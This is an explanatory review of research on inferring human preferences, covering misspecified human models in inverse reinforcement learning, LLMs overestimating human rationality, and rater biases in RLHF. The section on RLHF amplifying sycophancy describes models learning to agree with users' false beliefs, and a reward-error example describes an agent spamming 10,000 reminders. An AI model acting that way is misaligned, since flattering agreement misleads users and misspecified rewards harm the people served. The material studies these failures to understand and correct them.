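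Where no such model is available, Milli suggests relying on a kind of feedback that people rarely give by mistake. Twitter users click, reply and watch for many reasons, including anger and habit, but a user who selects "don't show me this" probably means it. Milli's system used that rare signal to estimate how much each more common signal indicates about what users value, and ran on data from millions of users. If people also press that button for reasons unrelated to value, the system will misinterpret every other signal as well.

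## How wrong can the model of human behaviour be before the inferred preferences go wrong?

An agent cannot infer both what people want and how they err from behaviour alone, so it has to assume a model of human behaviour, and nobody has an exact one. The agent can serve people well only if a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferred preferences. Proofs show that it does in some cases and does not in others.

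### A nearly correct model can fail completely

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in a human model by the KL divergence between how a person acts and how the agent assumes they act. The person's reward function depends on a few numbers, written θ, such as the value of reaching a destination. The agent picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its human model. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between this θ and the true one.

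Their first theorem is a negative result for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed human model, any set of observed actions and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose real behaviour differs from the assumed behaviour by a KL divergence of less than ε, in every situation and for every reward function, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are also this person's most likely ones, a condition intended to rule out freak data.

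The proof takes the observed actions as given and constructs a person to fit them. It starts with someone who behaves exactly as the agent assumes, and picks a true θ far from the one the agent will infer. For that θ only, it raises the probability of actions in a narrow window around each observed action until these are the most likely actions. Narrowing the windows brings the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The agent still infers the same θ, because its inference depends only on the observed actions and the assumed model.

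Hong and colleagues give an example that amounts to a person setting a dial between 0 and 1, where θ describes which end the person wants. The person wants low settings but has a quirk that makes settings in a tiny window next to 1 a billion times more likely than the agent assumes. The agent sees one setting of 1 and infers that the person wants high settings. If the window covers a trillionth of the dial's range, the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the agent's model of it is only about 0.01.

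However, the window is so narrow that the person sets the dial inside it only about once in 1,700 attempts. Any exact setting in the window is more likely than any outside it, which satisfies the theorem. But an agent that watched for longer would see more low settings than high ones and correct itself. Hong and colleagues also consider the construction unlikely in practice, since it requires a bias towards exactly the actions the agent happened to record.

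### When a small modelling error stays small

Their second theorem is positive:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

The average covers the situations the person actually encounters. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Once the curve starts to fall, it never rises again. For example, if θ is how much a person likes chocolate, increasing θ makes them less likely to pick vanilla, and increasing it further should never make them more likely to pick it. Hong and colleagues impose this condition on both the real and the assumed behaviour.

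If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.05, the bound is 2 ÷ 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.2, which corresponds to a typical error in θ of about 0.45. That error is small if θ ranges from 0 to 100, but large if θ ranges from 0 to 1.

With plenty of data, the bound follows from how well each candidate θ fits. Average surprise measures how badly a θ fits, and it is the average of −log(probability) that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. It is lowest when a model's probabilities match the person's real ones. At the true θ, the assumed model exceeds that minimum by the KL divergence, 0.05. No θ can go below the minimum, so the average surprise of the inferred θ, which fits best, is at most 0.05 lower than that of the true θ. Strong log-concavity means that a θ at distance d from the inferred one has an average surprise at least (c ÷ 2) × d² higher. For the true θ, 0.25 × d² is therefore at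 most 0.05, so d² is at most 0.2.

A small c can make the bound useless even when the human model is good. For a choice between two options whose utilities differ by θ, the noisy-rational formula with β = 1 has a curvature of P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the better option. This is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to choose either, but less than 0.007 when θ is 5. If θ can be that large, the bound is about 300 times the divergence. It is hard to learn how strong people's preferences are when they almost never make mistakes, because their choices barely change as their preferences become stronger.

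The condition fails outright in some simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up from the centre is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if θ is between 4 and 6. Someone who moves up might have a low θ or a high one, so a slight modelling error could switch the agent's conclusion from one to the other.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two specific biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about what one's actions will do. Both bounds grow in proportion to the bias. For false beliefs, the bound is

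2 × number of actions × largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)² × Δ

where the discount factor γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, and Δ is the largest total error in the probabilities the person assigns to an action's outcomes. In one of their test tasks, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, this comes to 75,000 × Δ. A person who misplaces a single percentage point of probability has a Δ of 0.02, and the bound is then 1,500, which guarantees nothing useful.

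The errors in their experiments were far smaller than these bounds allow. In three grids of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava and facing a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction at each step. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others undervalued later rewards. The agent assumed noisy rationality and chose among 64 possible values for the goal, from 1 to 4. In all three grids, small divergences between the agent's model and the person's behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the agent inferred the pad's position from 10,000 observed actions by simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

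Ten people also played Lunar Lander. They tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate them and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then changed the agent's model of the human in steps, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation, and the inferred position became more accurate as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the agent had to infer only one number, and nobody searched for the modelling errors that would reduce accuracy most.

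### From a small reward error to a large regret

The positive theorem bounds the error in the inferred reward function, not the regret of an agent that acts on it. Hong and colleagues explain that regret cannot be bounded without knowing which environment the agent will act in, because some environments amplify small errors.

Suppose an agent watches an office worker and correctly infers that signing a contract is worth 5. It also infers that each reminder sent to the client is worth 0.01, when the true value is −0.01. The squared error is only 0.0004. If the agent can send at most 10 reminders, it signs the contract, sends all 10, and has a regret of 0.1. If it then gets access to an email system that allows 10,000 messages, the same inferred reward function, with the same error, leads it to send 10,000 reminders and have a regret of 100.

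### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in an agent's model of human behaviour are harmless when the agent has unlimited data. An error is harmless under their stricter standard if the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, and under their weaker standard if both functions have the same best policies.

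| Assumed human model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | No guarantee even if the model is right | None |
| The person is noisy-rational | A wrong β, and nothing else | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred utilities, so the agent still ranks every policy correctly. If a traveller's real β is 2 and the agent assumes 1, the agent infers that the direct flight is worth 20 and the one-stop flight 12, when their true values are 10 and 6.

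The weaker standard allows people to err in many ways, provided the action they take most often in each situation is the best one. Random errors usually meet this condition. But if a systematic error makes a worse action the most common one, the agent can be wrong about which policy is best, however long it watches.

A wrong discount factor can do harm under either standard. The person in the earlier example halves the value of anything a day away, so they value tomorrow's kale, worth 10, at 5 and usually pick today's ice cream, worth 6. Suppose the agent knows that ice cream is worth 6 but assumes that a day's delay reduces a reward's value by only 10%. To explain the same choices, it must conclude that kale is worth about 5.6, since 0.9 × 5.6 is about 5. It then serves ice cream even when planning for the person's long-term interest, though kale's true value of 10 would still be 9 under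 the agent's own discount factor.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, although extensive behavioural research suggests that the rate falls as the delay grows.

The problem affects nearly every natural human model, not just the noisy-rational one. For example, a reward function might give 9 for entering a room and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. For a person with a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth −9 on entry, so the two cancel and the person behaves as if neither existed. The agent therefore cannot tell whether they are part of the person's reward function. With a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty is worth only −5 on entry, so each visit has a net value of 4. Two reward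 functions that fit the person's behaviour equally well under one discount factor can therefore have different best policies under another. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. They also show that, even with a correct human model, the agent has no guarantee of finding the best policy if it moves to an environment where actions have different effects.

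These results seem to conflict with the finding by Hong and colleagues that small biases cause small errors, but Skalse and Abate require the best policies to be exactly right and allow any reward function. Hong and colleagues accept a small error and assume that the data could identify θ if the human model were right. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but their 2023 theorems do not cover that case. They also note that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the problem. For example, if only one event ever earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

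### A known bias can help, and the wrong model can hurt

*Human irrationality* tested how often an agent learns more from a person whose bias it models correctly than from a rational person. It tried eight kinds of bias in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For every kind except the one based on loss aversion, the agent learned more from the biased person at some strength of the bias.

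The paper also reports a simulation of drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever reward function they had, so the agent typically gave the true one a probability of about 25%, the same as chance. For drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the probability was about 50%, because those who cared most about speed drove off the road to overtake.

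When the agent instead assumed that biased people were noisy-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. A noisy-rational model can explain this only if the person values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

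Knowing the kind of bias, but not its exact strength, was often enough for the agent to do much better than it did with the noisy-rational assumption. A roughly similar model of the bias, such as one that used the wrong formula for short-sightedness, was also enough. But these results come from simulated people with one bias each, and real people have several at once. An agent that corrects for one bias may misread the effects of another.

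### Options the person never considered

A model of human behaviour also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never notices it. An agent that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

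Under the noisy-rational formula, this error grows quickly. Suppose the agent starts out undecided between two theories, one in which the flashy packet is worth 2 units more to the shopper and one in which it is worth 2 units less. With β = 1, the purchase has a probability of 88% under the first theory and 12% under the second, so after one purchase the agent is 88% confident that the shopper prefers the flashy packet. After ten such purchases, the odds are more than 400 million to one. If the agent knew that the shopper saw only the flashy packet, both theories would predict the purchase with certainty, and the agent would stay undecided. LLM agents face the same problem whenever a user picks from the first few search results and the agent assumes that the user considered every result.

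Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mismatch in grid worlds, with 24 trials of each. They measured regret against an agent that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every kind, because the agent usually ended up with an equally good route. The averages differed because of rare disasters:

| Mismatch, when the person overlooks the best option | Average regret | Largest regret |
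|---|---|---|
| The agent's list includes everything the person considered, and more | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| Each has some options that the other lacks | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The worst errors happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the agent assumes they had. Suppose a person knows only two routes, both through lava, and picks the less bad one. If the agent's assumed options leave out the worse route but include many better ones, the agent infers that the person likes lava, when in fact they dislike it.

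Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent should err towards assuming too many options. This makes complete reversals less likely, but it can still mislead the agent, as in the peanut example, where the agent's list is too long. They also prove that average regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either list and mismatches in both directions are equally likely. Real mismatches are unlikely to be so balanced, because software can list every product in a shop and people notice only a few.

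### What language models assume about people

An LLM agent may have no explicit formula for human error. Its model of human behaviour is implicit in how it predicts and interprets what people do, so researchers have to test the agent to find out what that model is.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, ran such tests on models from 2024. They asked the models to predict people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems, and compared the predictions with the real choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, where 1 would be a perfect match. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to people's real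 choices.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models read descriptions of 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.97. People also tend to interpret one another's choices as rational, even though people often choose irrationally. An agent that mistakes its users' errors for preferences can therefore still seem to understand them very well, and users may agree with its account of other people.

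Some later models show the same tendency. Economists tested five models on a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and everyone chooses at random, the average will be about 50 and the best answer about 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is 22, and so on down to 0. People usually stop after a few steps. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models played as if both first-year students and experienced scientists would reason further than they do, and often lost by playing "too smart". The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as GPT-4o, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

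Instructing a model to act like a person can make its predictions more human. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models given such instructions accurately reproduced human biases, but in most cases failed to reproduce how those biases change under mental strain. An agent would need to know how they change to help a tired or distracted user.

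Other recent studies look at the choices models make themselves, which is weaker evidence about how they predict people will behave. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that larger models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes models that overweight small probabilities, as people do, and proposes misinterpretation of human preferences when learning from human behaviour as one cause of such biases.

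In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Every model chose the expensive product more often when the purchase was described as a treat or an upgrade than when it was described as routine. People do the same, and a leading theory is that such descriptions make them care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. A model can therefore match people's choices in familiar cases for different reasons, and its predictions may fail when prices or products change.

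### Inferring a user's false beliefs during a task

An agent can adjust its model of human behaviour to each user as they work, instead of relying on a fixed model. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, AAAI 2026) presents a method for users who forget things. The method assumes that users act sensibly on what they believe, but that lost memories make some of those beliefs false. For example, a person looking for a phone may search an unlikely room because they have forgotten where they last used it.

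Their test is a simulated T-shaped maze. The user can look at an object, such as a ball, in a room at the bottom, and must then walk to the arm that holds a matching object. At each step, every memory of the object has a probability m of disappearing. Users with perfect memory look once and walk straight to the correct arm. At m = 0.4 they look several times before setting off, at m = 0.7 they sometimes turn back to check again, and at m = 1 they skip the room and guess.

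The agent observes what the user sees and does, but not what they remember. It keeps a set of candidate values of m and simulates many possible memories for each one. After every move, it gives more weight to the candidates under which that move was likely. Its average error in m fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could remind the user of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It rarely interrupted users with m of 0.3 or less and gave many more reminders to moderately forgetful ones. When m was 0.9 or more, it mostly gave directions, because these users would forget a reminder at once.

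The accuracy of these results depends on how closely the agent's model of the human matched the simulated users. The agent knew the maze, the user's goal and the rule by which memories disappear, so it had to infer only the value of m and the user's current memories. If it did not know the goal, it could also explain a user's repeated returns to the room by inferring that the user likes being there.

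## What do raters' errors do to a language model trained on their judgements?

The Bradley–Terry rule behind RLHF assumes that each rater has a settled opinion of every answer and reports it with random errors. Real raters often have no settled opinion, and some of their errors are biased in one direction. The reward model learns this bias, and further training can make the language model's behaviour more biased than the ratings.

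### How often do raters contradict themselves?

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for self-contradiction in two collections of ratings. In PRISM, people scored how much they liked chatbot replies, from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of items with nearly the same meaning that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more.

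In the harm ratings, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in the main analysis, but a broader count in the appendix put the figure at 55% of about 44,000 pairs. The rate therefore depends heavily on which pairs are counted. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

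Some of these contradictions are probably harmless. Raters are unlikely to have strong views about a greeting, for example, and if their scores for it vary at random, they average out. But Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the raters were more lenient, giving harm scores 13 points lower on average. In simulated panels of five raters per request, with a score of 50 as the cut-off for "harmful", removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The appendix reports 17 requests that flip when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does, but does not show how 18.6% follows from these counts.

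It is unclear whether the new verdicts are better. The researchers sorted raters by comparing how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied over randomly chosen requests. Requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can also look inconsistent. There was no independent record of how harmful each request was, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model. The harm ratings also come only from people in the United States judging English requests, and *PluriHarms* collected no ratings of model replies.

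The researchers estimate that showing raters 5% of the items twice, to check whether they contradict themselves, adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. This finds careless raters, but it misses a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", because that rater gives the same answer both times.

Stressful work may also shift what raters reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* and describe how to test it, but they have not yet measured it. Shifts that most raters share would not average out, even if the raters worked independently. Suppose rested raters pick the better of two answers 70% of the time and exhausted raters 40%. If half the ratings come from each group, the better answer wins 55% of comparisons. If 80% come from exhausted raters, it wins only 46%, and a reward model trained on these ratings scores the worse answer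 higher.

### What raters believe about the agent

A rater who compares two actions by an agent may also consider what the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who recommends it to a clumsy driver may cause the car to go off the cliff.

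To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, the researchers showed people pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After attention checks removed 113 of the 259 participants, the researchers analysed data from 46 people per group, using only the answers that participants were extremely confident about.

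People who had watched the video of the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had watched the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. Still, one short video changed how people rated identical driving, so a reward model fitted to their ratings would depend partly on what they had seen beforehand.

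Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge actions by how well the agent will be able to follow them up after training. They prove a bound on the cost of getting this wrong. Suppose a rater misjudges, by δ, the total reward that will follow one particular action in one situation. Compared with training on ratings from someone with ideal beliefs, the loss is at most

δ ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 20. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors, that the trained agent obeys every preference, and that a preference about one situation does not affect behaviour in others. The last assumption is false for language models, which generalise from every example.

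The bound extends to several misjudgements if δ is set to the largest of them. It then needs a factor of two, because a rater who overrates a bad action by δ and underrates the best action by δ can prefer the bad action even when it is almost 2δ worse.

They also simulated an agent on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent usually scored best when the simulated rater knew how often it moved at random. This was true when it moved at random half the time, 30% of the time or never. At half the time, it scored −7.36 on average with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who thought it was flawless. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 1.47 with a rater who knew this and 3.11 with one who thought it was flawless.

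### How training amplifies a slight lean

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes, even when the user is wrong. Raters can cause it by slightly preferring answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how this preference passes through the reward model and grows in the final stage of training.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree with it or correct it.

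1. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons.
2. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the reward model scores the agreeing answer log(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20 points higher.
3. In the final stage of training, with a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward ÷ λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

With λ = 0.1, the third step multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model agreed 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 1.86, which means it now agrees 65% of the time. The result depends strongly on λ:

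| λ | Factor by which the odds of agreeing grow | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

In this example the reward model fits the ratings perfectly and the optimisation works as designed. The same mechanism would help if raters preferred the correction 55% of the time, because training with λ = 0.1 would then reduce agreement from 20% to about 3%.

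A real model can agree or disagree in many different ways, with different scores. For this general case, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) ÷ Z

where p is how often the starting model agrees, A is the average of exp(reward ÷ λ) over its agreeing answers, C is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. Agreement rises exactly when A is larger than C. When λ is large, so that training changes the model only a little, this amounts to asking whether agreeing answers score higher on average.

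Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high scores can determine the effect of training when λ is small. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming, score 3. Agreeing answers score −0.6 on average, and with λ = 10 training makes agreement slightly rarer. But with λ = 1, A is 2.34 and C is 1, so training makes agreement more common.

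Whether the reward model favours agreement on average depends on the average log-odds, not on how often raters prefer agreement. The log-odds, log(P ÷ (1 − P)), is averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model favours correction on average. This result requires that the ratings follow the Bradley–Terry rule. If they don't, the average log-odds must be large enough to outweigh the rule's misfit to guarantee that agreeing answers score higher on average.

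Shapira and colleagues then measured the bias towards agreement in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The reward models gave agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated many replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

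They also derive the smallest change to training that stops sycophancy from increasing. It reduces the reward for every agreeing answer by λ × log(A ÷ C) whenever the user's belief is false and A exceeds C. In the example with two answers, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the raters' lean and leaves agreement at 20%. This guarantees only that training doesn't make the model more sycophantic. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and knowledge of which users' beliefs are false. Without that knowledge, it would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

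### When more ratings cannot help

Even an unlimited number of ratings may not reveal which answer is better. Consider two possible worlds:

| | Better answer | How often raters choose the better answer | How often raters choose X |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | X | 60% | 60% |
| World 2 | Y | 40% | 60% |

In both worlds X gets 60% of the votes. A million ratings would be enough to estimate that share to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the same ratings would be equally likely in either world, so no analysis could tell the worlds apart. If the better answer is worth 10 points more, any agent that relies on these ratings has an expected regret of at least 5 in one of the worlds. Choosing at random gives an expected regret of exactly 5 in both.

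An agent can favour one world over the other only by adding an assumption or getting another kind of evidence. The Bradley–Terry rule assumes that raters choose the better answer more often than not, which rules out World 2 without any evidence against it. An expert who picks the better answer 90% of the time in either world would provide another kind of evidence. If the two worlds are equally likely beforehand, a single verdict from this expert makes the agent 90% sure which answer is better, while the million ratings leave it at 50%.

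Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, presents a theorem about this kind of ambiguity. In a fraction α of prompts, raters are biased, and there are two possible worlds that disagree about which answer is better on those prompts. An agent that picks the wrong world loses G in average value. The raters' choices on those prompts differ from an even split by ε, so ε is 0.1 if they split 60–40. After n ratings, the agent's regret in at least one of the worlds is, according to the theorem, no less than

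(G ÷ 4) × exp(−n × α × κ)

where κ is about 8ε² when ε is small. It is the KL divergence between a single rating in one world and a single rating in the other. Only a fraction α of the ratings land on biased prompts, so n ratings provide a total divergence of at most n × α × κ. While that total is small, no test can reliably tell the worlds apart.

Gaikwad then adds an oracle, which flags the biased prompts but does not reveal which answer is better. The agent waits for flagged prompts and goes by the majority of their ratings. To bring its regret down to a target η, it needs about

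log(G ÷ η) ÷ (2 × α × ε²)

prompts. For example, suppose 1% of prompts are biased, raters split 60–40 on them, and the target is 1% of G. The lower bound then requires about 4,000 ratings, and the method with the oracle needs about 23,000 prompts, of which about 230 are flagged.

These formulas depend on what the agent observes. In the paper's latest version, a variable w, which is +1 in one world and −1 in the other, determines both which answer is better and which way raters lean. Raters choose the better answer with probability ½ + w × ε, so ε = 0.1 gives the two worlds in the table. If the agent sees only which answer each rater chose, the KL divergence between the worlds is zero. Regret then never falls below G ÷ 4, however many ratings there are, so the true lower bound is higher than the theorem's. The oracle does not help either, because X gets 60% of the votes on flagged prompts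 in both worlds.

The proofs instead assume mirror-image votes, with X winning 60% in one world and 40% in the other. Both bounds then hold, and the number of ratings or prompts needed grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (α × ε²). Halving the raters' lean (ε) quadruples this number, and halving the share of biased prompts (α) doubles it. In this case the gap can shrink exponentially as ratings accumulate, although the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", suggests it is permanent. The oracle's benefit is saved labour, since raters need to judge only the 230 flagged prompts.

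Even with mirror-image votes, the agent needs more than a flag marking a prompt as biased to determine whether to follow the majority or reverse it. Such flags are also hard to build. One method Gaikwad suggests is to flag prompts on which two preference models trained on separate data disagree, but if all raters share a bias, both models would learn it and agree. In the latest version of the paper, Gaikwad specifies simulations to test the theory but reports no results from them.

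### The rater as a narrow channel

Even an unbiased rater can convey only a limited amount of information. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models the rater as a communication channel with two stages. The person first forms a judgement based on what they want, then expresses it as a rating or comment. Each stage can lose information, so the feedback carries no more than the narrower stage lets through, a limit Cao calls the capacity, C. For example, a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit.

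The lower bound applies to a task in which the person wants one of M equally likely things, each of which calls for a different action. In the simplest case, where the agent either gets the action right or fails completely, its chance of failure is at least

1 − (C + 1) ÷ log₂ M

with C in bits. If there are 1,024 possibilities, log₂ M is 10. An agent that receives one bit of feedback fails at least 80% of the time, and one that receives a comment worth five bits fails at least 40% of the time.

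This formula does not include the size of the training set, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome the limit. However, the definitions give the agent only one piece of feedback about each thing a person wants. The extra labels concern other people's wants or other occasions. If the same person answers nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions about the same want, the answers can carry nine bits, and the bound falls to zero.

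Repeated feedback can't recover information that was lost before the rater answered. A rater who misreads a contract and then answers 100 questions about it, all based on that misreading, is reporting the same judgement 100 times. Together, the answers can't contain more information about what the rater wants than that judgement does.

The lower bound can also be far too optimistic. In the example with two worlds, the ratings carry zero bits of information about which answer is better, and M is 2. The formula gives 1 − (0 + 1) ÷ 1 = 0, although the true chance of failure is 50%.

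Cao pairs this with an upper bound from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a small failure probability,

true error ≤ error on the training data + √((KL + log(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ 2m)

m is the number of training examples, and KL is the divergence between the distribution of the agent's settings after training and a distribution fixed before training. The KL term grows as the agent adapts to its data. Cao shows that the average KL term is at most m × C plus some further terms, where C is now measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

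This limit grows in proportion to m, so dividing it by 2m leaves C ÷ 2, which does not shrink with more data. For one-bit feedback, the limit allows a gap of at least √(0.69 ÷ 2) = 0.59 between the training error and the true error. Above about 2.9 bits, the allowed gap exceeds 1, which guarantees nothing because the error can never be more than 1. An agent whose actual KL term is much smaller than the limit has a better guarantee, but that guarantee no longer comes from the rater's capacity.

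The two bounds apply to the same error only if the training data come from the same artificial set of M wants and the agent's training error is calculated from a score that uses only the feedback but equals the true loss on average. Constructing such a score requires a model of how people's feedback depends on what they want, and behaviour alone cannot supply that model. Cao leaves measuring real raters' capacity to future work.

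### Trusting some comparisons less than others

If raters' errors are biased in one direction, changing a β shared by all comparisons cannot correct them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* instead gives each comparison its own β, which depends on the answer the rater chose.

One of its examples is a problem by Tversky and Kahneman. People read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The method should discount ratings that favour this answer but trust a rater who sees the mistake and chooses "bank teller".

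It works as follows:

1. A language model acting as a judge reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. The comparison gets β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (t − D))), where t is the value of D at which β is one half and k determines how sharply β falls around it.
3. Engineers fit the reward model with these values of β and train the language model against it as usual.

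With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. If three raters make the biased choice (D = 0.9) and one chooses the correct answer (D = 0.1), the three biased choices start with a combined weight of about 0.05, while the correct one starts with 0.98. The reward model therefore learns to prefer the correct answer.

The main experiment used questions designed to reveal 29 kinds of cognitive bias. The researchers created the ratings themselves, marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of comparisons. Before training on these ratings, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

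| Share of ratings that favour the biased answer | Unbiased answers after training with β = 1 | With β adjusted for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle column also shows amplification. When three-quarters of the ratings were biased, ordinary training produced a model that almost never gave the unbiased answer. Neither other fixed values of β nor random ones did better. Adjusting β also helped a second language model, whose rate of unbiased answers rose from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. The adjusted training made no significant difference on a general test of truthfulness.

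Using the method requires knowing a good deal about the bias beforehand. The researchers sorted the questions by type of bias and labelled 20 examples of each type to check the judge. If the judge tended to misidentify the biased answer, they reversed its verdicts for that type. These labels supply the information about direction that Gaikwad's flags lack. They also used questions with known answers to choose t and k. A company that trains a chatbot would have such answers for probability puzzles, but not for most questions about tone, politics or personal advice. Discounting a choice on those questions could overrule a real preference.

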